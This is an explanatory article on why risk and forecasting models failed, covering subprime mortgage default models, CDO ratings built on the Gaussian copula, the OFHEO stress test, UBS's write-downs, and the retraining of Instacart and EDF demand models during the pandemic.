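Nobody outside a lender can observe soft information, so the evidence for its disappearance is indirect. If loan officers use their own judgement, borrowers with the same score will often pay different interest rates. In 1997, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios together explained 3% of the variation in rates, and by 2006 they explained 50%. The spread of rates at a given score also narrowed, by about 6.8% a year for scores below 600 and 2.5% a year for higher ones. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), the published version of the study, also reports that the interest rate on a loan became a worse predictor of default as securitization grew.

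The researchers also tested other explanations. Cheaper funding might have led lenders to accept riskier borrowers knowingly, but then interest rates at a given score should have spread out. Borrowers might have found ways to inflate their scores, but then scores should have dropped soon after the loan, especially for borrowers with low scores. In a separate set of loans, such drops were more common among borrowers with high scores. Finally, the researchers ran the test within the earlier period. Models fitted to low-documentation loans from 1997 onwards were off by only about one percentage point for 1999 and 2000, when default rates were 11% to 12%. The model therefore worked on new loans as long as lenders behaved as before.

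A longer loan history would not have solved the problem, and Rajan and colleagues argue that it would probably have made the problem worse by mixing loans from different regimes.

### House prices and the analysts' scenarios

Gerardi and colleagues put most of the blame on house prices. American prices peaked in 2006 and then fell steeply, and an owner who owes more than the house is worth can't escape trouble by selling. They split the growth in foreclosures into two parts:

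change in foreclosures = sensitivity of foreclosures to house prices × change in house prices

Analysts could have misjudged either part. To find out which, the researchers read reports that five large investment banks wrote between 2004 and 2006. In August 2005, analysts at a bank the researchers call Bank B set out five scenarios for securities backed by that year's subprime loans. The percentages are yearly changes in house prices.

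| Scenario | House prices | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Up 11% for the life of the loans | 15% |
| (no name) | Up 8% for the life of the loans | 15% |
| Base | Growth slows to 5% by the end of 2005 | 50% |
| Pessimistic | No change for three years, then up 5% | 15% |
| Meltdown | Down 5% for three years, then up 5% | 5% |

In the meltdown scenario, the analysts forecast losses of 17.1% of the money lent. House prices then did slightly worse than the scenario assumed, and by 2008 estimated losses on comparable loans were between 17% and 22%. The analysts' forecast of the losses that would follow from a given fall in prices was very good.

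The weak point was the probabilities assigned to the five scenarios. Their weighted average implies that house prices would rise by about 5% a year. The meltdown scenario, with a probability of 5%, added less than 0.9 percentage points to the expected loss, but would have added 4.3 at a probability of 25%. The analysts did not discuss the meltdown's consequences, although their own tables showed widespread defaults. *Conditional Insight, Unconditional Disaster* attributes what appears to be the same table to Lehman Brothers and points out that only the meltdown threatened the top-rated (AAA) securities.

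Most of the banks' data began in 1998, so it contained almost no falling house prices. Analysts at Bank A wrote in June 2005 that for this reason they would not project losses for price growth below 2.5%. By December they had found a way to study a steep fall. Bank C's analysts compared cities instead. In Greeley, Colorado, where prices had risen 6% since the loans began, 20% of borrowers were behind on their payments, compared with 2% in Bakersfield, California, where prices had risen 87%. When Gerardi and colleagues extended Bank C's curve relating delinquency to price growth to a 20% fall in prices, it gave a delinquency rate of 35%. The actual rate was 37%.

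Standard & Poor's, a rating agency, was the exception. For a scenario in which prices fell by 30% in half of the areas and by 10% in the rest, it forecast losses of 5.8%, less than half of Bank A's figure for the same scenario.

Gerardi and colleagues also made their own forecasts, using records of home ownership in Massachusetts. They fitted models to data up to 2004, gave them the actual later house prices, and measured how many of the foreclosures among subprime buyers by the end of 2007 the models could explain. A model fitted only to 2000–2004, when prices rose rapidly, accounted for about 85% of foreclosures among people who had bought in 2004 and 63% among those who had bought in 2005. A model fitted to 1990–2004, which included a severe local slump, accounted for only a little over half and a third, respectively. The longer record included falling prices but few subprime buyers, and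 the model fitted to it underestimated how much riskier those buyers were.

Ordinary loan records were also flawed because they counted a struggling borrower's refinanced loans as successes, even if the borrower refinanced several times and then defaulted on the last loan. Refinancing was easy while house prices were rising, so the data from the boom included many such loans.

Confidence in house prices outlasted the boom. In a December 2005 report, Bank A called the risk of a national decline "remote" and noted that prices had not fallen in any year since at least 1992. Bank C published regular updates after prices turned. The title of its December 2006 update included "early stabilization signs", the September 2007 update was called "Near bottom on HPA" (house price appreciation), and the title of the next, in November, began with "UGLY!"

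Falling prices can't explain everything that Rajan and colleagues found. Their model under-predicted defaults on loans from 2001 to 2004, and national prices did not drop below their level of two years earlier until August 2007. For later loans they measured how much of the error remained after they refitted the model each year and then gave it the actual change in each state's house prices over the following two years:

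| Year of loan | Error with 1997–2000 weights | Refitted each year | Refitted, with later house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 points | 8.3 points | 4.9 points |
| 2006 | 25.5 points | 15.1 points | 6.1 points |

House prices account for about 40% of the refitted model's error on 2005 loans and 60% on 2006 loans. Lost soft information may not explain all of the rest, since prices in a borrower's own town could fall further than the state average, and some owners took out second loans that the data missed. Gerardi and colleagues accept that a hidden decline in lending standards could explain why their own models fell short, but they think the models' poor description of how foreclosures respond to prices could also explain it. The loans of 2001 to 2004 are the best evidence that careless lending mattered independently of house prices.

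The benefit of refitting in this table is also larger than any lender could have obtained. The model for 2006 loans used the two-year results of loans made up to the end of 2005, and those results were not complete until the end of 2007. At the start of 2006, a lender had full two-year results only for loans made before 2004.

The fall in prices counts as input drift if the model includes expected house prices, because a slump moves that input into a range that the old data barely cover. If the model leaves them out, the fall counts as relationship drift, because loans with the same credit score and loan-to-value ratio start to default more often.

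### The stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders or guarantee them. In June 2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home loans. Their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), used a stress test to decide how much capital they needed to absorb losses. The test, which took effect in 2002, ran their existing loans through a default model, assumed ten years of bad conditions, and calculated the resulting losses. In a paper in Fannie Mae's own series, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and his co-authors concluded that the risk of insolvency for a company that met the standard was "effectively zero".

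Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control, and the Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) reconstructed the part of OFHEO's stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had estimated the model's weights from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated them. During the crisis, defaults were four to five times as high as the model predicted, even when the researchers supplied actual house prices and interest rates. At the end of 2007, for example, the actual two-year default rate was about 2%, against a forecast of about 0.5%.

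The researchers then re-estimated the same model every quarter on the latest seven years of data, which cut the errors after 2006 by about half. The weights on the loan-to-value ratio had changed the most. In data from before 2000, a loan for more than 90% of a home's value was about four times as likely to default as one for less than 60%. In data from 2001 to 2008, it was sixteen times as likely.

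An improved version of the model added credit scores, documentation, local unemployment and county house prices. Unemployment and county prices did most to improve its forecasts, while credit scores and documentation made little difference. The researchers compared the capital that each version would have required with the legal minimum for guarantees, 0.45% of the loans:

| Version of the model | First quarter above the minimum | Capital required when the government took control |
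|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original weights | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
| Re-estimated each quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.70% |
| Re-estimated, with added variables | Near the end of 2007 | 3.70% |

Re-estimating the model would therefore have given about nine more months of warning. That would have been useful, but by late 2007 the companies already owned or guaranteed most of the loans that ruined them.

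The assumed house prices were a separate weakness. OFHEO's stress scenario copied a 1980s slump in Texas and neighbouring states, in which prices rose slightly for ten quarters and then fell to 11% below their peak. New loans are most likely to default in their first few years, so the assumed fall came too late to cause the most defaults. The actual national fall was 18% and began immediately. With that price path and the improved model, the required capital would have exceeded the minimum by the third quarter of 2006, two years before the takeover. However, nobody knew that path in 2006, and Frame and colleagues don't think the failure to imagine it proves that the test was badly designed.

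They are more concerned about the rule that the test ignore future lending. More than half of the companies' loans that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 could not have included them, however good its model. In 2002, government auditors had advised against including new loans because any assumption about them would be speculative.

OFHEO had legal and political reasons to leave the model alone. The law required a test specific enough for anyone with the data to repeat, so the agency published every equation and weight in a formal regulation. Changing a weight then meant repeating the rule-making process. Publication also let the companies see which risks the test would miss. Changes were politically difficult too. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, and OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget every year. In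 2005, after OFHEO had investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, OFHEO's initial budget came with a condition that its director be replaced. Frame and colleagues infer from this that staff would have been reluctant to make changes that hurt the companies. They have no direct testimony, but the circumstances make the inference plausible. Someone at OFHEO could have believed the weights were out of date and still been unable to change them.

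### Credit card defaults

Credit card models failed differently. In *Bankcard performance during the great recession*, Calem, Jagtiani and Mester (2020) fitted separate default models to different groups of consumers, using credit records from March 2000 to March 2008, then predicted defaults through 2013. The models fitted the earlier years very well, but in the recession they greatly under-predicted defaults by prime consumers (those with good credit), especially people who had received high credit limits during the boom. They predicted too many defaults by subprime consumers.

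Rajan and colleagues, by contrast, found the largest errors at the lowest scores in their mortgage study. If a card lender had noticed that total losses were higher than forecast and raised every forecast by the same proportion, its forecasts would have improved for prime customers but worsened for subprime customers.

Two studies from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia also found that prime customers' losses rose the most in proportion to their usual level. *Forecasting Credit Card Portfolio Losses in the Great Recession* found that models could project losses as large as those that occurred if they were fitted to a period with a serious downturn, but could fall far short otherwise. In the Massachusetts results, however, a history with a slump gave worse forecasts because it included too few of the borrowers in question. A more complex model would probably not have made up for either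 kind of missing data, since complex models did not generally beat simple linear regression in *Credit Risk Modeling in Segmented Portfolios*.

### Ranking and level

The credit bureau Experian argues in *Where Business Models Worked, and Didn’t, and Are Most Needed Now* that credit scoring models "generally held up pretty well" through the crisis, and better than more complex models of whole markets. People with weak credit defaulted more often than people with strong credit before, during and after the crisis, even though the overall default rate changed dramatically. Experian sells credit scores, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

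American Banker's *Number Crunchers* blames lenders for relying on the FICO score for more than it was designed to do. The article overstates its case by denying that a score predicts delinquencies at all, since FICO scores are meant to reflect the chance of a missed payment. But a score can rank borrowers correctly by risk without showing how many of them will default in a given year.

The mortgage evidence supports the defence only in part. Borrowers with low credit scores continued to default more often. But Rajan and colleagues also tested how well their model distinguished loans that defaulted from loans that did not, allowing for a shift in the overall default rate. On a scale where a perfect model would reach 100%, theirs reached 7% on the loans it was fitted to, about 3% on loans from 2001 and 1% on loans from 2006. This shows that a default model can get worse at ranking loans as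 well as at predicting the overall default rate, though it doesn't show that the credit score itself ranked borrowers badly, because the model also used other information.

Even a perfect ranking would not have protected a lender. Suppose that a lender earns $4 on every $100 it lends if the borrower repays and loses $36 if the borrower defaults. It breaks even at a default rate of 10%. It has three equal groups of applicants:

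| Credit score | Forecast default rate | Actual default rate | Forecast profit per $100 | Actual profit per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2% | 5% | $3.20 | $2.00 |
| Middle | 5% | 12% | $2.00 | −$0.80 |
| Low | 9% | 25% | $0.40 | −$6.00 |

The model ranks the groups correctly. All three forecasts are below 10%, so the lender approves everyone, expecting to earn an average of $1.87 per $100, but loses $1.60 instead. With accurate default forecasts, it would have lent only to the first group. Its reserves are also too small, because it planned for an average default rate of about 5% and the actual rate was 14%.

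Ranking applicants by risk is enough for a lender that can fund a fixed number of loans, provided that the safest applicants are still worth lending to. Other uses depend on the level of predicted risk. Experian's *Validating Consumer Credit Scores in a Time of Extreme Uncertainty* lists setting interest rates, calculating loss reserves and running stress tests among lenders' uses of predictive models. An error in the level causes errors in all three. A fixed cut-off also depends on the level. Subprime lenders commonly treated a score of 620 as a threshold, and that rule is safe only as long as a score of 620 corresponds to roughly the same risk of default as it did when the lender chose it.

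## Ratings of mortgage securities before and during 2008

Lenders sold most of their subprime loans, and the investors who ended up with the risk relied heavily on credit ratings. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominated the ratings business. Their highest rating, AAA, meant that an investor should almost never lose money. To rate a mortgage security, analysts had to forecast how many borrowers would default and how likely they were to default at the same time. *Anticipating market model failure* (Whitmore, 2014) reports that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

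### Pools and tranches

A bank that securitizes mortgages puts them in a pool and divides the claims on the borrowers' payments into layers, or tranches. Payments go to the senior tranche first, and losses fall on the lowest tranche first. Suppose a pool contains 100 equal loans, a defaulted loan pays nothing, and the senior tranche is owed the equivalent of 80 loans' payments. The senior tranche loses money only if more than 20 loans default.

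Suppose also that each loan has a 5% chance of default. If the defaults are independent, the chance that more than 20 loans default is below one in ten million. If the loans all succeed or fail together, it is 5%. In both cases, five loans default on average. Default correlation, the tendency of loans to default together, therefore doesn't change the average loss, but it determines how much of that loss reaches the senior tranche.

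The lower tranches were harder to sell, so banks bought them from many pools, pooled them again and issued new tranches against them. The resulting security is called a collateralized debt obligation, or CDO. According to *The CDO Machine*, a chapter in the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, most of the new tranches were rated AAA even though the securities behind them were typically rated BBB or A. Banks and rating agencies justified the higher ratings by arguing that the pools were diversified, so if one BBB security failed, the next was unlikely to fail too.

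BBB tranches from different pools can all fail at once. Suppose that in every pool the BBB tranche absorbs losses between 5% and 8% of the pool's value. The BBB tranches lose nothing as long as the pools lose 2% to 4%, but they are all wiped out if a national slump raises losses to 10% in every pool. A CDO that holds only these BBB tranches is then worthless, including its AAA tranche, while the senior tranches of the original pools may still be intact.

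### The Gaussian copula

By 2005 banks and rating agencies commonly used a formula called the Gaussian copula to estimate the risk of joint defaults. Its simplest version covers a large pool of identical loans that all depend on one common factor, such as the state of the economy:

P(default share > x) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1−ρ) Φ⁻¹(x)) / √ρ)

Here x is a share of the pool, p is the probability that any one loan defaults, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between borrowers' fortunes. Φ(z) is the probability that a quantity with a standard bell-curve distribution falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Such a quantity falls below −1.64 about 5% of the time, so Φ⁻¹(0.05) is about −1.64.

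The formula treats each borrower's financial health as

√ρ × M + √(1−ρ) × e

where M is the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, and e is the borrower's own luck. Both follow the standard bell curve. A borrower defaults if the total is below Φ⁻¹(p), which happens with probability p. In a large pool the borrowers' individual luck averages out, so M alone determines what share of them default. The formula gives the probability that M is low enough to push this share above x.

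For the senior tranche in the example, x is 20%. With p = 5% and ρ = 0.05, the expression inside the outer Φ is

(−1.645 + 0.975 × 0.842) / 0.224 ≈ −3.69

and the probability of a loss is about 0.01%. Other inputs give very different answers:

| Chance that a loan defaults | Risk to senior tranche, ρ = 0.05 | Risk to senior tranche, ρ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.01% | 4.3% |
| 10% | 2.0% | 14.6% |

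Raising the correlation from 0.05 to 0.30 multiplies the risk by about 380, and doubling the default probability multiplies it by about 170. An error in the correlation is hard to notice in ordinary years because it leaves the average default rate unchanged. The model that Rajan and colleagues fitted to late-1990s loans was off by much more than a factor of two for subprime loans made in 2006.

### How the agencies chose their inputs

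Gary Witt helped run the CDO group at Moody's until September 2005. He told the inquiry in *Statement of Gary Witt* (2010) that, until June 2005, Moody's rated mortgage CDOs by replacing the real pool with a smaller number of independent bonds. This number was called the diversity score. He gives the example of 100 BBB bonds of $1 million each, with a senior tranche of $70 million. Each bond has a 5% chance of default, about what Moody's assumed for BBB. If analysts treat the pool as ten independent bonds of $10 million each, the tranche loses money when more than three of them default. The chance of that is about 1 in 900, which earns a rating two steps below the top. If they treat it as 20 independent bonds, the chance of a loss is 1 in 30,000, and the tranche easily gets the top rating.

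For a large pool of similar bonds, the diversity score can't exceed one divided by the default correlation. Moody's assumed a correlation of 14% between two securities backed by the same type of riskier mortgage, which limits the score to about seven. With a score of seven, the same calculation gives a risk of about 1 in 270. But the average score for CDOs built from lower-rated securities was 17 in 2003 and 14 in 2004. Many of these pools contained several kinds of asset, and Moody's assumed a correlation of only 3% between a prime and a subprime mortgage security.

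These figures had little data behind them. Witt told the commission that Moody's lacked a good model of how mortgage securities default together, so its staff "made them up" by asking analysts how closely related they thought the securities were.

In June 2005 Moody's switched to the Gaussian copula and a new set of correlations. It had more data by then, but from a period of rising house prices and very few missed payments, when unconventional mortgages were still rare. Analysts then adjusted the results by hand. They raised the correlation for securities from the same region, for example, but made other technical choices that lowered it. In Witt's sample of the new figures, the correlation is 27% for two subprime securities issued a year apart, but only 4% between a subprime security and one backed by slightly better loans. (The copula measures correlation differently, so these figures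 are not comparable with the earlier 14%.) Both kinds of loan depended on American house prices, and treating them as almost unrelated made a mixed pool look much safer.

*Blame the Models* (Daníelsson, 2008) explains why the data were misleading. When jobs are plentiful and house prices are rising, people default because of personal misfortunes, which are largely independent of one another. In a downturn, they default for a shared reason. The correlation between defaults is therefore low in data from a boom and rises when the boom ends.

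Moody's based the other input, the default probability, on its own existing rating of each mortgage security. Its CDO analysts did not examine the underlying loans, so any mistake in a security's rating carried over to the CDO's rating. "We had to be looking for a problem. And we weren't looking," Witt told the commission. The ratings of the securities could also be hasty. Daníelsson retells a New York Times account in which Moody's gave one analyst one day to process the credit data for a pool of 2,393 mortgages worth $413 million. Moody's had no direct access to the loan applications and did not consider verifying the information to be its job. It first estimated losses of 2% on a CDO that included the security backed by this pool, and later raised the estimate to 27%.

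### Warnings and downgrades

S&P and Moody's had both published warnings about the mortgage market. The Senate investigation *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* cites a September 2005 S&P report titled "Who Will Be Left Holding the Bag?" In *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*, Moody's chief executive defended his company by telling senators that it had commented on looser lending since 2003, but that neither it nor most others had fully foreseen how severe or fast the decline would be. The warnings show that analysts knew lending standards were falling, though not that anyone expected AAA securities to fail. They were a good reason to test the ratings against much higher default rates.

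Mass downgrades began in July 2007. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* reports that on one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or put under review for a downgrade more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs. For securities issued in some of the years after 2005, the average cut was ten steps on a scale of 21 or 22, according to Whitmore. Moody's eventually replaced its CDO correlations with figures two to three times as high.

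### Why the agencies rarely updated their models

Witt knew of only one substantial change to the way Moody's modelled mortgage CDOs between September 2000 and September 2007, the switch to the copula. In 2004 he published an alternative that would have required larger cushions below the AAA tranches, but Moody's did not adopt it for these CDOs. His superiors approved a study to check the assumptions behind a few CDOs, but a contract dispute prevented him from buying the software for it.

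Witt also lacked staff. The number of deals was growing 50% a year, banks kept hiring his best analysts, and his boss once refused to pay $20,000 more for an experienced candidate. He worked on the new model at night and on weekends.

Frank Raiter, S&P's former head of mortgage ratings, told Congress in 2008 that a better model, which used data on individual loans, had been ready in 2001, but that S&P had decided against adopting it for budget reasons. His group already rated 92% of the market, and improving the model would not have increased revenue. Whitmore concludes that the agencies did not keep their models up to date because they faced too little competition.

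Witt describes how competition discouraged accuracy. Banks that issue securities pay for the ratings and can choose whichever agency rates the securities highest. He recalls that when the commercial property group at Moody's raised its standards early in the crisis, its market share fell from 75% to 25%. A statement of facts by the US Department of Justice quotes a 2007 remark from Moody's about the conflict between winning business and maintaining quality: "we hand the dilemma off to the team [managing directors] to solve." The two explanations are compatible because issuers often bought more than one rating. S&P would not have gained customers by making its model more accurate, and it could have lost many by making it stricter.

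It is less clear how much issuers gained by shopping for the best rating. Benmelech and Dlugosz, in *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), found that tranches rated only by S&P were more likely to be downgraded than tranches rated only by one of its rivals. But more than 80% of tranches had ratings from two or three agencies, which left less room for shopping. Shopping could still have had a broader effect if all three agencies were lenient for fear of losing business.

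Moody's published its methods, just as the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published its stress test. Witt thinks this did more good than harm, but he concedes that issuers designed securities to fit the published rules and that any change to the rules immediately affected existing ratings. Issuers also learned to exploit the rules for mortgage pools, which is another example of the Lucas critique. Whitmore cites Michael Lewis's account of how they raised a pool's average credit score by adding loans to recent immigrants, who had good scores because they had never borrowed and so never missed a payment.

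Witt also argues that Moody's could not easily have justified much higher correlations in 2005. The extra interest that investors demanded on AAA tranches of mortgage CDOs had fallen from more than 0.6 percentage points in 2003 to less than 0.3, so the market seemed to regard them as increasingly safe. But many of these investors relied on the ratings, so their confidence was weak evidence that the ratings were right.

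Daníelsson suspects that many buyers understood the risk and used AAA ratings to get around limits on what they could hold. He points out that some AAA-rated investment vehicles paid 200 basis points more than AAA-rated corporate bonds. He may be right about some pension funds, but that doesn't explain why banks that created CDOs kept so many of the AAA tranches.

### UBS and its AAA holdings

The Swiss bank UBS wrote down about $42.8 billion on mortgage-related and similar securities in 2007 and the first half of 2008. In April 2008 it published an explanation for its shareholders. UBS's lawyers and internal auditors prepared the underlying report with help from outside firms, according to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission, the bank's regulator, investigated separately and confirmed UBS's findings in *Subprime Crisis*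 (2008).

About half of UBS's write-downs, $21.7 billion, came from "super senior" tranches, which rank above the other AAA tranches of a CDO. UBS assembled CDOs and sold the lower tranches, but it kept the super senior ones because they paid too little interest to attract many buyers. UBS could borrow cheaply because of its high credit rating, and it lent to its trading desks on the same favourable terms whatever they bought. A desk could therefore profit from a tranche with a tiny return by holding enough of it. By the start of the crisis UBS held $50 billion of super senior tranches, and it wrote down more than two fifths of that amount.

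UBS's main daily measure of risk was value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss a portfolio should rarely exceed, such as on one day in a hundred. The bank gave the AAA rating so much weight in this calculation that the super senior tranches seemed to add no risk, and they did not appear in key internal reports. Reports to senior managers also left out positions the bank had hedged, even when the hedge covered only the first 2% to 4% of losses. Until August 2007, senior managers did not know how much UBS could lose on American mortgages.

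UBS relied mainly on stress tests that it built from historical statistics. Its staff had considered harsher assumptions but rejected them as unrealistic. The regulator criticized senior managers for not challenging the tests enough.

UBS had other warnings. Some competitors began reducing their exposure to American housing in the third quarter of 2006. The bank's research analysts gave investors a telephone presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?" From early 2007 they asked whether models could value subprime securities at all, though they did not expect AAA securities to suffer. Internal auditors told a risk committee that a AAA-rated CDO could deteriorate much more suddenly than other AAA debt. The committee asked for a detailed analysis of the investment bank's positions, but it arrived after the crisis had begun. Meanwhile, the teams that dealt in CDOs and mortgage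 securities asked for higher risk limits, according to Risk.net's *UBS report lists failures in risk management*.

The regulator found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken excessive risks to earn bonuses. They increased the bank's holdings as late as the second quarter of 2007, which suggests they believed the positions were safe. But they were under pressure to catch up with competitors, and the bank's risk controllers were under pressure to approve deals quickly. Most business lines had no limit on the face value of these holdings. Such a limit would have restricted the losses despite the faulty risk figures, because it doesn't depend on a forecast.

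The traders thought they could sell the super senior tranches at short notice if necessary. UBS had also invested part of its emergency cash reserve in AAA-rated securities that it expected to be able to sell within a month. When buyers disappeared, the bank could not sell these holdings as planned, and it wrote down $1.99 billion on the reserve.

### The formula, the inputs and human judgement

The Gaussian copula was not the only cause of the bad ratings. In the example above, the formula gives a risk of 0.01% or 4.3% depending on the correlation, so an analyst who used the higher correlation would have had a clear warning. Moody's had also rated mortgage CDOs for years with an older method that did not use the copula. Witt compared the two methods on a sample pool in which the lower tranches absorbed the first 21% of losses. For the tranche above them, the copula gave an expected loss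 of 0.0113% and the older method gave 0.0050%, so the copula was stricter.

Witt was defending his own record and his former employer's, but he also had reservations about the formula. The bell curve assigns very low probabilities to extreme events, and he thought the copula might have made ratings too generous for CDOs built from higher-rated securities. Those CDOs were a minority, however, and the others performed worst. He thought the main failure was that the models did not reflect the declining quality of the loans.

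In *Bad models or bad modellers* (2008), the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q, argued that the problem was the assumption that house prices always go up, which would ruin a simple model's results as surely as a complex one's. He overstated how common the assumption was, because some bank analysts had modelled falling prices but thought them improbable. But his point about complexity holds for the ratings, which failed under both of Moody's methods.

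The insurer AIG also misjudged the inputs to its model. It sold protection against losses on pools of loans, and in late 2005 a new manager, Gene Park, asked colleagues how much of a typical pool was subprime. The professor who had built the model guessed 10% and a risk analyst guessed 20%, but the actual figure was 95%, according to Lewis's account as Whitmore retells it. Park persuaded AIG to stop selling the protection in 2006, but AIG still suffered some of the largest losses in the crisis because it was bound by the contracts it had already signed.

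In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang studied 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 and found that the direct output of a rating agency's model was more accurate than the ratings the CDOs received. Human adjustments therefore made some ratings worse, adding to the error of a model that was already too optimistic. This suggests that the formula was not the only problem, and it fits Witt's and Raiter's accounts of commercial pressure.

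Still, the agencies' dependence on models spread the damage. Benmelech and Dlugosz blame models that ignored economy-wide causes of default. They also point out that CDOs were structured so similarly that one mistake in a model affected a great many of them.

### What risk models can measure

In *Blame the Models*, Daníelsson mainly argues that banks and regulators expect too much of risk models. To show how uncertain even simple risk estimates are, he calculated the one-day value at risk (VaR), the loss that should occur on only one day in a hundred, for $1,000 of IBM shares on 1 May 2008. Using five common methods and samples of one, four and ten years, he got estimates ranging from $17.70 to $32.60. Backtests can't easily identify the best method, because a valid test usually needs at least five years of data, and the older data may no longer reflect current conditions.

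In his view, models work best for small, frequent losses, such as those on a single trading desk, because there are enough past examples to build and test the models. The same software can also estimate a loss expected once in a thousand years, but nobody can check that estimate. The estimates for senior tranches have this problem. If the risk of a loss really is 0.01%, only one tranche in 10,000 should fail, and the thousands of tranches issued in the same few years aren't independent tests of that figure because they all depend on the same housing market.

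Daníelsson's other objection is that people react to risk estimates and so change the risk. High ratings made CDOs easy to sell, and the commission found that demand from CDOs allowed lenders to make more mortgages than they could otherwise have sold. This helped push up house prices and made the ratings look sound for a while. But in a crisis, investors all see their risk estimates rise and try to sell at once. In August 2007 the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs said the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". On a bell curve, even one such day should not occur in the lifetime of the universe, so the model was wrong about how markets behaved.

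Daníelsson concludes that good management protects a bank better than good models, though he offers no data to show that the better-managed banks survived. His argument against letting banks use their own models to set their capital requirements is stronger. A bank whose model estimates more risk has to hold more capital than its competitors for the same assets, so each bank has a reason to prefer a model that estimates less. If regulators respond by setting common standards, banks will end up with similar models and be more likely to sell the same assets at the same time.

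## Demand forecasts in the pandemic and the 2022 inventory glut

The pandemic upset automated forecasts twice. In the spring of 2020, people changed what they bought and where they spent their days, many within a week or two, and forecasts for things as different as egg supplies and electricity use were visibly wrong. The second change was slower. In 2021 and early 2022, American shoppers turned from furniture and televisions back to travel and restaurants, and large retailers found they had ordered far too much.

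### Spring 2020

At the end of February 2020, searches for products related to covid-19 took less than a week to fill Amazon's top ten in several countries. Will Heaven described how such changes affected business software in MIT Technology Review that May, in an article that JL (2020) reposted as *How Consumers' Weird Pandemic Buying Behavior Is Messing Up AI Models*. A company that supplies sauces and condiments to shops in India received bulk orders unlike anything in its inventory system's training data, and the system's predictions failed. This account comes from a consultancy helping the company and includes no error figures.

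Featurespace, which detects credit card fraud, had much less trouble. Its software looks for spending that is out of character, such as expensive purchases or payments in new places. During lockdown people made fewer of these and otherwise kept to their old habits, so the software had less reason to flag honest customers. According to the company's founder, engineers had to step in only for a surge in purchases of garden equipment and power tools. The same shock broke the condiment supplier's system because it had to predict how much people would buy, while Featurespace's software only had to judge whether a purchase looked odd.

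The best-measured retail case is Instacart, an American service whose workers, called shoppers, collect groceries for customers from ordinary stores. Instacart can't check the shelves directly, so a model estimates the chance that a shopper will find each item. From mid-March, panic buying cleared out items that the model had predicted would be in stock. *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reports that a measure of how well the model predicted availability fell from 93% to 61%. Engineers had been training the model on several weeks of shoppers' reports. They cut this to ten days at most and updated the predictions every hour instead of every three hours. By June the measure had recovered to about 85%.

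Instacart later described a faster fix, which was to change the decision rule instead of the model. Suppose the service lists every item with a predicted chance of at least 70% of being in stock, and panic buying makes all the predictions 20 points too high. An item with a prediction of 75% is then in stock only 55% of the time. Raising the threshold to 90% restores the old standard immediately, while the model is still learning. But a blanket threshold shrinks the selection by also hiding items that panic buyers never touched. Instacart reduced this problem by setting different thresholds for different retailers, places and kinds of product.

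### Electricity demand under lockdown

Electricity companies can store little of what they generate, so they forecast demand to plan production. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) studied the type of model that their employer, the French power company EDF, relies on most. It adds up the separate effects of temperature, time of year, day of the week and recent consumption. They fitted the model to data from 2012 to August 2019, and its average error was 1.39% in the months before the lockdown and 4.83% in the lockdown's first month. EDF's experts had to correct the forecasts by hand.

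With offices and factories closed, demand every day resembled a Saturday's. The model had learned how demand normally changes from one day to the next, including the rise from the weekend to Monday, so it kept predicting too much.

To repair it, the researchers gave each effect a multiplier that could change over time:

forecast = θ₀ + θ₁ × temperature effect + θ₂ × day-of-week effect + …

One method chooses the multipliers that best fit past consumption but weights each observation by e^(−μ × age), so that data count for less as they age. Another, the Kalman filter, adjusts the multipliers after every new observation, with larger adjustments when their current values are assigned more uncertainty. In one version, the researchers raised this uncertainty sharply on the first day of the lockdown. They also tried applying the changes seen in Italy, which had locked down a week earlier, and treating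 every day as a Saturday.

| Version of the model | Before lockdown | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Old data given less weight | 1.26% | 3.94% | 1.97% |
| Kalman filter | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter given the lockdown date | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Adjusted from Italian data | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Every day a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
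| Weighted mix of all methods | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

Nearly half of the Kalman filter's improvement in the first month came from the lockdown date, which a person had to supply. With a more rigid filter, almost all of the improvement came from the date, which cut the error from 4.81% to 2.79%. Anyone who followed the news knew the date, but it would have taken days or weeks to tell from the consumption data alone that something lasting had happened.

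The Italian adjustment was the best individual method on the first two days, when France had almost no lockdown data of its own. Later, Italian demand recovered faster than French demand, and the adjusted model did worse than the unchanged one. The Saturday model was poor by itself. But because its forecasts were too low and the others' were too high, adding it to the mix reduced the first month's error from 3.01% to 2.54%.

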